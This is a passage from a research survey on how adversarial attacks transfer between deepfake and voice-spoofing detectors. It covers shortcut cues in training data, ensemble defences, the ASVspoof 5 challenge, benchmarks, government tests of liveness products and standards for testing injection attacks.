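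The figure is an upper bound only for these sources and these two attacks. An attacker who used the target's outputs to improve a fake, instead of picking from a finished set of fakes, might do better. The restricted pool also still included sources with the same kind of pretraining as the target, which mattered a great deal.

### What the detectors had in common

Two detectors with the same architecture may also share training data, so simple averages could mislead. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared matched pairs of detectors. To measure the effect of architecture, for example, they held the pretraining and training data of the source and target fixed, and compared pairs that shared an architecture with pairs that did not. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the attack success rate.

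| Property shared by source and target | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Type of training fakes | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The main pattern also held when the researchers left out any one architecture or any one set of training fakes. No group of detectors was consistently the better source, so an attack's success depended on the match between source and target.

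The effect of pretraining is the most awkward for defenders. In most of those comparisons the two detectors had different architectures, so they shared no weights, only the images and task used in pretraining. Mamede and colleagues suggest that later training on fakes does not erase the sensitivities a network acquires in pretraining, but they did not examine the detectors' internal workings to check this.

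Detectors of AI-generated images show a similar pattern. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, tested seven of them, three built on CLIP. Images altered to fool one CLIP detector reduced the AUC of the other two to between 0.03 and 0.20. The AUC could fall this far below 0.5 because the attack altered real images as well as fakes and so reversed their ranking. These altered images left two convolutional detectors at 0.93 or above. One of the CLIP detectors was trained on the same data as the two convolutional ones, so shared training data was not enough for strong transfer in that case.

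In that study, images altered against any one detector left at least one other detector almost unaffected. Altering images against six detectors at once, however, lowered the AUC of the seventh to between 0.02 and 0.36, whatever its architecture.

The numbers from the study of 60 detectors may not apply to detectors with defences against adversarial examples, because none of the 60 had any. Adversarial training reduced transfer in tests by Serrano and colleagues, at least on familiar faces. The study of 60 detectors also trained each combination only once, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the variation between detectors.

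The detectors' accuracy on unaltered images was also modest. Their mean AUC was 0.931 on the type of fake they had trained on, but 0.753 on a mixture of all types and 0.626 on images from Celeb-DF. Most of the detectors had trained on one type of fake and were tested on four. If a detector only just catches an unfamiliar fake, a small change to the image can make it miss, so attacks might transfer less between better detectors. They might also transfer more, if good detectors tend to rely on the same cues.

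### Lessons for defenders and evaluators

A secret detector may be built largely from public parts, such as CLIP's weights and a standard dataset. Two products built from the same parts may share a weakness, so a fake made to fool one has a better chance of fooling the other. A buyer comparing products could ask which pretrained model and datasets each one uses. Mamede and colleagues propose testing whether more robust pretraining would make attacks less likely to transfer to detectors built on it, which would help many developers at once.

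Limiting feedback also matters, because a detector that returns a precise score or allows unlimited attempts lets attackers find the few altered fakes that work.

An evaluator who tests with only one source might wrongly call a target robust. Attack A would typically succeed about 7% of the time with one source chosen at random, but with the best source for each image, the median target accepted 96.94% of the fakes it had previously caught. A useful test includes several sources, some of which share the target's architecture, pretraining or data, and reports the best result as well as the average.

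Eddoubi and colleagues released a fixed set of images altered to fool all seven of their detectors. The images also lowered the AUC of each of nine other detectors. They call the set a necessary but not sufficient test because it contains no adaptive attacks.

### Shared shortcuts

Shared training data probably matters because detectors trained on the same recordings or pictures learn the same incidental cues. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) distinguish the traces that speech synthesis leaves from accidental features of how a dataset was made, such as the amount of silence around the speech. Detectors can use these accidental features as shortcuts, and can do the same with the speaker's identity, which Dao and colleagues tried to hide.

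Rubio and colleagues first compared bona fide and fake recordings in the ASVspoof data. In the 2019 edition, the non-speech parts separated the two classes well, and the silence before the first word would be enough to recognise some speech generators easily. The researchers then altered only the non-speech parts of the fakes, where synthesis leaves little trace. If a detector makes more errors after this change, it must have been using those parts.

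The table shows the errors of four versions of one detector on ASVspoof 2019 test recordings, measured with a cost function at a fixed threshold. The costs after the change are approximate because they are calculated from the reported ratios.

| Training data | Distortions used in training | Cost before the change | Cost after the change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Noise | 0.004 | 0.26 | 65 |
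| ASVspoof 2019 and 5 | Noise | 0.006 | 0.10 | 17 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Noise, echo, compression and trimmed silence | 0.203 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| ASVspoof 2019 and 5 | Noise, echo, compression and trimmed silence | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

Adding the ASVspoof 5 training data reduced the reliance on silence but did not remove it, because those recordings have the same bias. Trimming the silence in training largely removed the reliance, but detectors trained this way had a far higher detection cost on unaltered recordings, so the ratios make them look better than they are. After the change, the detector trained on both datasets without trimming had the lowest cost. Some of the increase from trimming may come from the other distortions that Rubio and colleagues applied with it.

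Image datasets can also contain accidental differences between real and generated images. Singh, Verma and colleagues (*Fusion Under Component Failure*, 2026) checked 250 images of each class in a public set of 2,000 real and generated faces. All the real ones had one compression setting and all the generated ones had another. A program could sort them by that setting without reading any pixels, and a detector trained on such images may learn to recognise compression.

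If two detectors rely on the same accidental cue in their training fakes, a change that disturbs it can fool both, even if their architectures differ. This fits the 19-point effect of shared training fakes under attack B. But nobody has tested the link directly, since Rubio and colleagues studied one architecture and did not measure transfer, while Mamede and colleagues measured transfer without identifying the cues. Some of Mamede and colleagues' results also complicate the idea. Under attack B, attacks transferred 24% to 34% of the time between detectors trained on all four types of fake and those trained on swaps, animated faces or synthetic faces. The rate was only 13% to 14% with detectors trained on edited faces, although the mixed set also contained edited faces. Accidental cues in the training fakes also cannot explain the effect of pretraining, which appeared when those fakes were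 held constant.

### Do ensembles of different detectors help?

If attacks transfer because detectors share weaknesses, one response is to combine several detectors that have little in common into an ensemble. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, a 2019 paper, proposes training the members of an ensemble to disagree about which wrong answers are most plausible, so that an adversarial example for one is less likely to fool the rest. This method is of little use for detectors with two possible answers, because there is only one wrong answer.

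Using several detectors also doesn't ensure that they differ much. Singh and colleagues combined three detectors of AI-generated images that produced five scores, three of them from versions of the same detector. They tested the system on 14 awkward or damaged files. In both cases where only some of the scores were missing, the three related versions failed together because they share a preprocessing step. In one case the only remaining score indicated a real image, yet the system put the probability of a fake at 99.85%. Requiring scores from at least two different architectures would have prevented this. The study included no adversarial tests, but it shows that preprocessing is another component detectors can share.

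Ensembles of general image classifiers have done poorly in adaptive tests. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of defences were not significantly more resilient than their parts. One ensemble built for diversity had a reported accuracy of 57% under attack, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reduced it to under 5%. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a newer defence that combines a single network's predictions at several resolutions, and its accuracy fell from 62% to 11%.

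*D4* separates its models in another way, by frequency. An image's frequency spectrum describes it as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) found that generated images carry traces throughout the spectrum. A detector given about 6% of the frequency components still worked well. *D4* therefore divides the components among four models of the same architecture, without overlap, and spreads the most easily exploited components evenly. Each model undergoes adversarial training, and the four then vote.

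A theorem explains why this should help. It counts the independent directions in which a small change can fool the detector. For one model, the maximum is about

k = ε² × |g|² / γ²

where ε is the largest allowed size of the change, |g| is how strongly the model's loss reacts to changes, and γ is the rise in loss that flips the decision. Suppose now that n equally sensitive models have no components in common, and that the ensemble calls an image fake if any one of them does. The attacker has to fool them all, and the maximum becomes

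k = ε² × |g|² / (n × γ²)

An attacker has a quarter as many usable directions against the four models together as against any one of them, which makes a blind search harder. An attacker who knows the models' internals needs only one direction and can compute it, so the theorem guarantees much less protection in a white-box test. The voting rule also increases false rejections. If each of the four models wrongly rejected 1% of genuine images, independently of the others, the ensemble would reject 3.9%.

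In these adaptive tests, the attacker had no access to the detector's internals but could submit up to 50,000 versions of an image and use the detector's responses to adjust the attack. The table gives the success rate of the best of six attacks. Average precision, like AUC, measures how well a detector's scores separate real images from fakes, and 100% means perfect separation.

| Detector | Average precision, unaltered images | Best attack's success rate |
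|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three architectures (EnsembleDet) | 100% | 100% |
| Ensemble of three architectures (ARDD) | 100% | 100% |
| Ensemble of three architectures, adversarially trained | 100% | 97% |
| One model with all frequencies, adversarially trained | 98% | 93% |
| D4, four models with separate frequencies, adversarially trained | 93% | 28% |

Using different architectures gave almost no protection here, although it reduced the transfer of attacks between the 60 deepfake detectors. The tests differ because an attacker who receives answers from the whole ensemble does not need attacks to transfer from a substitute model. Adversarial training does not explain D4's advantage either, because the single model was also adversarially trained.

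D4 kept much of its advantage when it was trained only on pictures of bedrooms and tested on faces made by three image generators. The strongest attack succeeded 28%, 15% and 0% of the time against D4, compared with 95% to 100% against the single model. D4's average precision on unaltered faces fell to 78% for one generator.

The detector did worse on images from an older family of generators that it had not trained on, with an average precision of 59–67%. Hooda and colleagues combined it with a detector designed for those images, which raised average precision to 80–100% but also raised the attack success rate from 11–28% to 54–67%.

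The evidence for D4 is also thin in places. Each success rate is based on 100 images, so sampling error alone means the 28% could be anywhere from about 20% to 37%. Hooda and colleagues tried one attack aimed specifically at frequency traces, which hardly changed the average precision, but they left defence against white-box attacks to future work. An extra experiment on CIFAR-10, with attacks that use the models' gradients, gives some indication of how D4 might perform against them. With the smallest changes, the four-model version classified 59.8% of altered images correctly, compared with 1.7% for the single model, but its accuracy was only 1.2% when the changes were four times as large. The researchers suspect that ordinary photographs lack the spare frequency information that generated images have.

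They suggest that fake speech may have it, but did not test this. The shortcut that Rubio and colleagues found would be a problem for such a voice detector. A pause is quiet at every frequency, so models that analyse separate parts of the spectrum could all still learn to rely on it.

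## Public challenges and shared benchmarks

In most laboratory studies so far, the researchers who built a defence also chose the data and attacks that tested it. A blind challenge separates these roles. The organisers give every team the same training data, then release test recordings without saying which are fake. Each team submits a score for every recording, and the organisers calculate the errors. Teams cannot tune their detectors to test attacks they have never seen, and results from dozens of teams show more about the state of the art than one paper's choice of baseline. ASVspoof is a challenge of this kind for voice and LivDet is one for fingerprints, and face researchers hold their own competitions.

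A blind challenge is a weaker test than an adaptive one because the organisers finish the attacks before anyone enters. In the fifth ASVspoof challenge, teams submitted scores but not their detectors, so the organisers could not have computed an attack against a specific entry.

### The design of ASVspoof 5

For the 2024 edition of the challenge, Wang and colleagues, the organisers, used recordings of almost 2,000 volunteers reading audiobooks aloud, each with their own equipment. Earlier editions used studio-quality recordings of about 100 speakers. Two groups of outside speech researchers made the fakes for 2024. The organisers trained a substitute matcher and several substitute detectors on the first group's output, and the second group then tuned its fakes against these substitutes. In earlier editions, the organisers checked only that the fakes could fool a matcher.

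The evaluation set has 138,688 bona fide recordings and 542,086 fakes from 16 attacks that do not appear in the training or development data. Seven of the attacks are adversarial, a first for the series, and add a filter to a fake voice. Three target the detector, three target the matcher and one targets both. The organisers also applied various kinds of audio compression to part of the evaluation set. They cut the silence from the start and end of each recording, which removes one of the shortcuts that Rubio and colleagues found in ASVspoof data.

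One track tested detectors alone, and the other tested detection combined with speaker verification. Each track had a closed condition, in which teams could train detectors only on the challenge's own data, and an open condition, which also allowed outside data and pretrained speech models. The main measure for the combined systems is a cost:

cost = 1.58 × share of genuine users rejected + 0.16 × share of human impostors accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted

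The weights follow from the organisers' assumptions, described earlier, about costs and the share of fakes. A system that accepts everyone has a cost of 1. If all three error rates were equal, the cost would be 2.58 times that rate, so a cost of 0.076 would correspond to a rate of about 2.9%.

| System | Detector alone (EER) | Detector combined with matcher (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the organisers' two baselines | 29.1% | 0.574 |
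| Best entry, closed condition | 8.6% | 0.281 |
| Best entry, open condition | 2.6% | 0.076 |

The baseline detectors had done well on ASVspoof data a few years earlier, but the better of them added almost nothing against the new attacks. The organisers' matcher had a cost of 0.687 with no detector and 0.681 when combined with that detector.

### Good scores and bad thresholds

Besides the EER, the organisers measured every system's detection cost at a threshold fixed in advance. This measure is meaningful only if each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording would be if it were genuine than if it were fake. With the challenge's costs, the fixed threshold is −ln 1.9, or about −0.64.

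The best detector in the open condition gave scores between 0 and 1, all above the fixed threshold of −0.64, so at that threshold it would have accepted every fake. Its detection cost, which weights false rejects 1.9 times as heavily as false accepts, was 0.075 at the best threshold and 1 at the fixed one. Thirteen of the other 33 entries in that condition also had a cost of exactly 1 at the fixed threshold.

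Teams did not have to calibrate their scores. In their 2026 evaluation paper, Wang and colleagues showed that simple rescaling brings the winner's results close to the best it could achieve. The third-placed team had calibrated its scores, and its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138.

### Errors by type of attack

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect came from an old type of speech synthesiser that joins fragments of recorded speech. Attacks from two modern voice cloners were the easiest. Detectors that had learned the traces of neural speech generators may have found few of them in fakes made from real fragments, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

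Adding a filter aimed at the detector made one cloner's fakes substantially harder to catch. Filters aimed at the matcher did less damage to detectors, and the cost for the winner of the closed detection track went down on two of the attacks that used them. In the combined track, matcher filters raised the typical cost of the better entries by more than 0.1.

Pretrained speech models narrowed these differences in the open condition. Adversarial attacks were still generally harder to detect than ordinary synthetic or converted speech, but by a much smaller margin, and the old synthesiser became one of the easiest attacks to detect. The hardest was now a pretrained voice cloner with no adversarial filter, at a detection cost of 0.33. An adversarial attack is therefore not always the most effective in a fixed test, where the filter was computed for a different detector.

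Compression by a neural network was the most difficult recording condition. It also makes the labels problematic, because it leaves traces in genuine speech that resemble those of a speech generator. The challenge still counts this speech as bona fide, so a detector that simply looks for neural processing will reject genuine speakers.

### What the best teams used

The organisers list the main components of 16 leading entries across the two tracks. The training methods are mostly random distortions, such as noise, echo, compression and changes of speed, and sometimes extra fakes. Adversarial training is not listed. The descriptions are brief, so a team may still have used it, but it was evidently not something the leading entries had in common.

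Pretraining appears to have mattered far more. One team that entered both conditions of the detection track had an EER of 14.3% without pretrained models and 2.6% with them, although it also changed its classifiers and training distortions. Nearly all detection entries combined detectors, and the five best in each condition all used between two and ten.

The challenge did not compare the same detector with and without adversarial training, so it is unclear whether adversarial training would have helped these teams. A team could reach low error on attacks that included adversarial filters without any known use of adversarial training. Alavi's later experiments, in which the attacker computed a filter against the finished detector, suggest that this low error would not have lasted against an adaptive attacker.

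### Later systems on the same attacks

Detectors have improved since 2024, but much the same attacks remain difficult. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, trained the final stages of a matcher and a detector together to minimise the type of cost used in the challenge. Their cost of 0.196 was lower than the best closed entry's 0.281, though their detector used a pretrained speech model. The best open entry, which used 12 detectors and a matcher, had a much lower cost of 0.076.

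*Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network that sorts each attempt into three classes: the right speaker, another human speaker or a fake. On SpoofCeleb, a dataset built from recordings of celebrities, the network roughly halved the detection cost of an existing integrated system, from 0.24 to 0.13. On ASVspoof 5 it did no better than that system, scoring about 0.60. The remaining confusion came from six of the seven adversarial attacks and the old synthesiser.

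The same network had a cost of only 0.21 on the ASVspoof 5 development set, about a third of its cost on the evaluation set, which contains different attacks. Replacing its speech encoder with a large pretrained one reduced the evaluation cost to 0.45, even though it made the development result slightly worse.

*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (October 2026) reports a detector that does much better overall, with an EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, but its EER ranged from 0.48% on the easiest attack to 7.74% on the hardest. The hardest attack was the same pretrained cloner that open entries had struggled with in 2024, and an adversarial attack was also difficult, with an EER of 4.97%. The type of compression mattered less, with EERs between 2.88% and 4.48%. On SpoofCeleb the detector's EER was 0.03%, so that dataset can no longer separate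 good detectors from very good ones.

### Good results that do not travel

Dao and colleagues' comparison has already shown that one leading ASVspoof 5 entry did much worse on older data. The organisers had invited the five best teams in the open detection track to take part in that test, and four accepted. Each scored 3,000 bona fide recordings and 3,000 fakes from each of five other collections. The EER was above 10% in 19 of the 20 results and reached 26.6% in the worst, although none of the four teams had exceeded 4.3% on ASVspoof 5.

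More training data helped only up to a point. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on seven combinations of the 2015, 2019 and 2024 ASVspoof training sets and tested each version on 14 datasets. The lowest pooled EER was 12.7%, and no version had an EER below 21% on CodecFake.

WildSpoof, a 2026 challenge, tested combined systems on four datasets. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from the University of Zurich. Its detector, trained on SpoofCeleb, had an EER of 0.16% on that dataset's evaluation set. The table compares the cost of the complete system with those of two other entries.

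| Entry | SpoofCeleb | WildSpoof-TTS | ASVspoof 5 | ASV 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T01 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 0.232 |
| T02 | 0.161 | 0.133 | 0.027 | 0.254 |
| Zurich | 0.046 | 0.192 | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The Zurich system was the best of the three on the data it had trained for and the worst on everything else. Its detection cost on ASVspoof 5 was about nine times its detection cost on SpoofCeleb. Farhadipour and colleagues conclude that it needs training data with a wider range of attacks. The other two entries did much better on ASVspoof 5, so better results on its attacks are possible, but all three struggled on the 2022 data.

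### Leaderboards

Once organisers publish the answers to a blind challenge, it becomes an ordinary benchmark, and later developers can train on data very similar to the test data. Leaderboards built from such benchmarks are broader than any single challenge, but they protect less well against this kind of training.

The broadest voice benchmark is Speech DF Arena, which combines 14 public datasets. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used it to compare 12 open-source detectors and three commercial ones. All but one of the open-source detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019. The one with the lowest equal error rate (EER) on the ASVspoof 2019 test set, 0.12%, had an EER of 22.05% on ASVspoof 5. On ASVspoof 5, the commercial detectors had EERs of 9.9% to 16.3%, and the best open-source detector had an EER of 14.4%. Adding echo to the ASVspoof 5 recordings raised the EERs of three leading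 open-source detectors by about half.

Speech DF Arena (2025) ranks detectors by pooled equal error rate (EER), which applies a single threshold across all datasets. This can differ widely from the average of the EERs for each dataset. When the maintainers revised the figures for Whispeak, a commercial detector, its pooled EER rose from 3.00% to 8.06%, while its average EER rose only from 3.05% to 3.17%. The detector separates real from fake speech well within each dataset, but its scores shift between datasets, so a single threshold produces more than twice the error.

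*Teffic-Audio* (2026), a report by the Amphion Team, has since given a pooled EER of 1.45% for a detector with a plain design, compared with 15.7% for the best open-source detector in the 2025 comparison. Its training recipe combines 14 collections of fakes with nearly two million extra genuine recordings, gives each speech generator equal weight, and adds random distortions, but uses no adversarial learning. The training data include the official training sets of several of the Arena's benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence about wholly unfamiliar data than the number of datasets suggests, although the test attacks often differ from those in the training sets.

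Commercial detectors have reached still lower figures on ASVspoof 5. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report that the Arena listed four of them in November 2026 with EERs between 0.38% and 0.79%. They add that the Arena does not document which part of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data it uses. An easier part would give lower EERs than the full set of 680,774 recordings.

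Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which sells a competing detector, and they report an even lower EER of 0.14% for the company's product on the full set. It missed 302 fakes and wrongly flagged 219 genuine recordings. Almost half of the missed fakes came from the pretrained cloner that was hardest for the open entries in 2024, which makes the breakdown more believable. But the company ran the test itself on recordings whose labels were already public. Selvarajan and colleagues say that nobody tuned the model to any benchmark, but test scores cannot show whether its training data overlapped with the test. The detector caught more than 99.9% of the fakes from each adversarial attack, but those attacks are filters made in 2024 to target other detectors. They acknowledge that such a benchmark does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

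Leaderboards can restore some of the protection by keeping their test data private. DFBench (2025) uses unseen data so that developers cannot tune their models to it. Its best listed speech detector was 96.7% accurate, wrongly flagging 5.6% of real recordings and missing 1.1% of fakes. The detector comes from Resemble AI, one of whose models had an EER of 0.45% in the Arena's ASVspoof 5 results. The two tests differ in their recordings, how the threshold was set, and perhaps the version of the product, so the gap does not measure the effect of private data alone.

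## Tests of commercial systems and reports from use

Companies that sell biometric products seldom publish how they train their detectors. An outside test can show that one product misses fewer fakes than another, but it rarely shows whether adversarial learning was the reason. Resemble AI is an exception. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company automatically searches for everyday distortions that fool its production voice detector and retrains the detector on them, but the paper gives no error rates from before and after the retraining.

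Two US government bodies, NIST and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), have tested face detectors on images the vendors had not seen. Their results show how well commercial detectors work, regardless of how they were trained.

### NIST's comparison of face detectors

In early 2023, developers could each send NIST up to two prototype algorithms. Ngan and colleagues received 82 from 45 developers and ran them on NIST's computers, using about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 images of attacks in nine categories. The algorithms analysed each image by itself and could not use extra sensors or prompt the user to blink.

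NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation, in which an attacker poses as someone else. The table gives the best result from any algorithm on each type of fake. NIST named only the types that several developers' algorithms detected well.

| Type of fake | Fakes missed when the algorithm rejects 1% of genuine images | Genuine images rejected when the algorithm misses 1% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
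| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20.0% |

Different algorithms did best in different rows, so a buyer could not get all of these results from one product. Picking the best of 82 algorithms also makes the field look better than it is. Ngan and colleagues write that only a small percentage of them showed notable detection ability. The silicone mask result is no misses in 207 images, so the true miss rate could still be about 1.4%.

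The first two rows come from the same 1,417 attacks. The original pictures usually show the edge of the photo or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST zoomed in to crop these out, error rates rose for every algorithm, sometimes by a lot. Besides traces of printing, the algorithms had probably learned to detect the edges and hands, a shortcut like the silence in the ASVspoof recordings.

Results also depended on whether a detector was meant to catch impersonation or evasion, in which someone disguises their face to avoid recognition. Of the 82 algorithms, 27 also tried to detect evasion. On the same 619 images of type 4, the best algorithm for detecting impersonation missed 13% of the fakes and the best for detecting evasion missed 62%, when each rejected 1% of genuine images. Fewer algorithms attempted to detect evasion, which may explain part of the gap.

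Ngan and colleagues also added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and on most types of evasion. However, the test used a fixed set of fakes, and ensembles have done much worse against adaptive attacks.

### The Homeland Security tests

DHS has tested complete products for checking identity online, some of them with volunteers holding the phone, whereas NIST tested algorithms without live users. The 2024 DHS demonstration covered 21 products. Six were active, meaning the user has to do something, such as turn their head. The other 15 were passive and analysed images or short videos that testers had collected beforehand. About 660 volunteers provided the genuine samples, and testers carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks. DHS set a limit of 3% for both false rejects and false accepts,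 and it published the results without the vendors' names.

None of the active products met the limit for rejecting genuine users. Their false reject rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, according to *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update. Passive products were easier to use, and nine of the 15 met the limit. *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, on the same site, reports that the median active product rejected 15% of genuine users and the median passive one rejected none, although the worst passive product rejected 38%. It gives the best active product's rate as 6% instead of 3.5%, perhaps because only one of the articles averages over phones.

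Active products failed 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. The testers did not find consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone.

Security varied just as widely. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. One product missed 88% of the simplest fakes, which were screens and printouts, while the median product missed 2%. Fewer products met the limit as the fakes became more sophisticated.

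DHS ran a second round of tests in 2025, with six active and 12 passive products. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive products met the limit on rejecting genuine users, but only one of them also stopped enough attacks. That product, from Paravision, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and missed 1.7% of attacks. One active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% that DHS allowed. Another, from Idemia, met every limit. It rejected 4.8% of genuine users, missed 3.3% of attacks and took an average of 23 seconds per check.

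DHS changed both the products it tested and its limits between rounds, so the results do not show whether the market improved. The 2025 passive results suggest that many vendors set their thresholds to avoid rejecting genuine users, even though this meant missing more fakes.

### Poor light, different phones and no helper

Tests with good light and helpful staff may make products look better than they are in use. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, which DHS sponsored. They tested nine passive detectors, each from a different vendor, on selfies of 634 paid volunteers taken on three current smartphones. Eight of the products were already in use, and each vendor had set its product to reject 1% of genuine users.

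The volunteers took selfies under three conditions. In office light and in near darkness, a staff member guided them and asked for a new picture if the first was poor. In the third condition, the volunteers were alone in good light with an app that took the picture automatically, as a bank's app might. The table gives each product's false reject rate on the phone where it performed worst. A product that gave no answer was counted as rejecting the user.

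| Product | Office light, staff helping | Good light, user alone | Low light, staff helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Products below 3% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Product C made no errors in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Testing only in good light, or only on the Samsung in low light, would have missed most of the problem. Product B was far from its 1% setting even in the easiest condition.

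Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the conditions from the effects of the product and the phone. For a typical product, it predicts a false reject rate of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% when the user is alone and 5.4% in low light. The phone mattered almost as much as the vendor.

Only about half of the volunteers, roughly 300 people per phone, took part in the two guided conditions. Differences of one or two percentage points are therefore uncertain, and product G, which measured 2% in low light, could have a true rate slightly above the 3% limit. Chance can't explain the large failures.

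The study included no attacks, so its results cannot be used to rank the products on security, and a detector that accepted everyone would have had a perfect score. Howard and colleagues argue that false rejects can weaken security indirectly. Most users are genuine, and an operator who gets complaints may loosen the threshold for everyone, including attackers in good light.

Domain-adversarial training is meant to handle changes of light, camera and capture method. Product G handled them well, but without knowing how its vendor trained it, nobody can tell whether that was due to domain-adversarial training, a large pretrained model or more varied training images.

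### Commercial voice systems

In 2023, a commercial voice authentication system accepted 10% of single attempts in a test by researchers at the University of Waterloo.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested matchers and detectors separately in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. Voices cloned by models trained on only minutes of the victim's speech got past speaker verification up to 82.7% of the time. The paper describes the verification systems as commercial, but a published list of the models tested names only ECAPA-TDNN, an openly available research matcher. The 82.7% is therefore weak evidence about any particular product, and it measures the matcher without a detector in front of it.

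The detector result is more relevant to adversarial learning. Hong and colleagues combined a large pretrained speech model with AASIST, a common detector design. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on fakes from the kinds of speech generator it had been trained on and 24.84% on fakes from other generators. Background noise also increased its errors. Leading ASVspoof 5 entries showed the same kind of gap on other datasets. Commercial detectors score much better on public leaderboards, but vendors may have trained them on fakes from the generators used there.

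### What the standards test

Buyers who cannot inspect how a product was trained often rely on certificates, whose value depends on what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for presentation attacks, specifies what a laboratory must report. In a comment to NIST, the Biometrics Security iTC (2023), an expert group on security evaluations, complained that the 2017 edition mainly defined metrics and gave little guidance on how to run the tests. Two laboratories could therefore follow the standard but test a product with fakes of very different quality.

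The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, so tests under it do not include adversarial changes to an image file. A laboratory could in principle include a physical adversarial pattern, such as the printed glasses in the AdvFAS study, as one species of fake.

European standards bodies published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing defences against injection attacks. iTeh Standards dates the first edition to November 2024, and a revised edition followed in 2025. The specification requires laboratories to test products with genuine users as well as injected fakes, since a product could otherwise pass by rejecting everyone. It does not cover testing of cryptographic protection, such as signatures that prove which camera took a picture.

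An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation. ISO/IEC plans to publish it in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article about a test laboratory. The first working draft, from April 2025, shows how such a test may work, though later drafts may differ. It sets three levels:

| Level | Minimum variety of fakes | Minimum injection methods | Time for the evaluation |
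|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None; the developer can declare conformity | None | 2 to 3 days if a laboratory does it |
| Substantial | 10 species | 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | 15 species | 3 | At least 30 person-days |

Under the draft, the evaluator looks for an attack that succeeds, rather than calculating an average share of detected attacks. If an attack succeeds and the evaluator can repeat it, the product has a vulnerability, and the evaluator rates how hard the attack was. The rating adds up points for time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometric data and the level of supervision. The product fails if the attack's rating is at or below the level of the test. A product can therefore pass at the substantial level even though a harder attack fooled it, which leaves what the draft calls residual risk.

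This design is closer to an adaptive test than ISO/IEC 30107-3 is, because the evaluator works against the actual product and can change approach when something fails. The number of days allotted limits the evaluator's effort. The product also has to handle at least 300 genuine attempts, and the draft recommends a false reject rate of no more than 15%. That is five times the limit in the DHS demonstration, so a certified product could turn away one genuine user in seven.

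The draft's examples of injected fakes include replayed recordings, deepfakes, morphed faces (blends of two people) and synthetic voices, but not adversarial examples. An evaluator could still choose to test adversarial examples, and their ratings would depend on what the attacks required. An attack counts as high from 40 points, and it gets 11 points if it requires knowledge that only a small team inside the company has. An adversarial example computed from a product's secret internals would therefore rate as a harder attack, and might fall outside a substantial-level test. One made on public models that transfers to the product gets no points for inside knowledge. The draft's method could catch such an attack if laboratories looked for it.

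The third set of rules, NIST's digital identity guidelines, applies to the organisations that run logins. The guidelines allow biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, so a cloned voice or face is not enough for an attacker to log in. The first public draft also required a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, but that rate does not count fakes. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the final version adds requirements on detecting injection attacks. Kantara, which certifies services against the guidelines, has published matching criteria. The guidelines are not a test of detectors, so a service's resistance to adversarial examples will be known only if the laboratory that evaluates its product tries them.

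### What fraud reports can show

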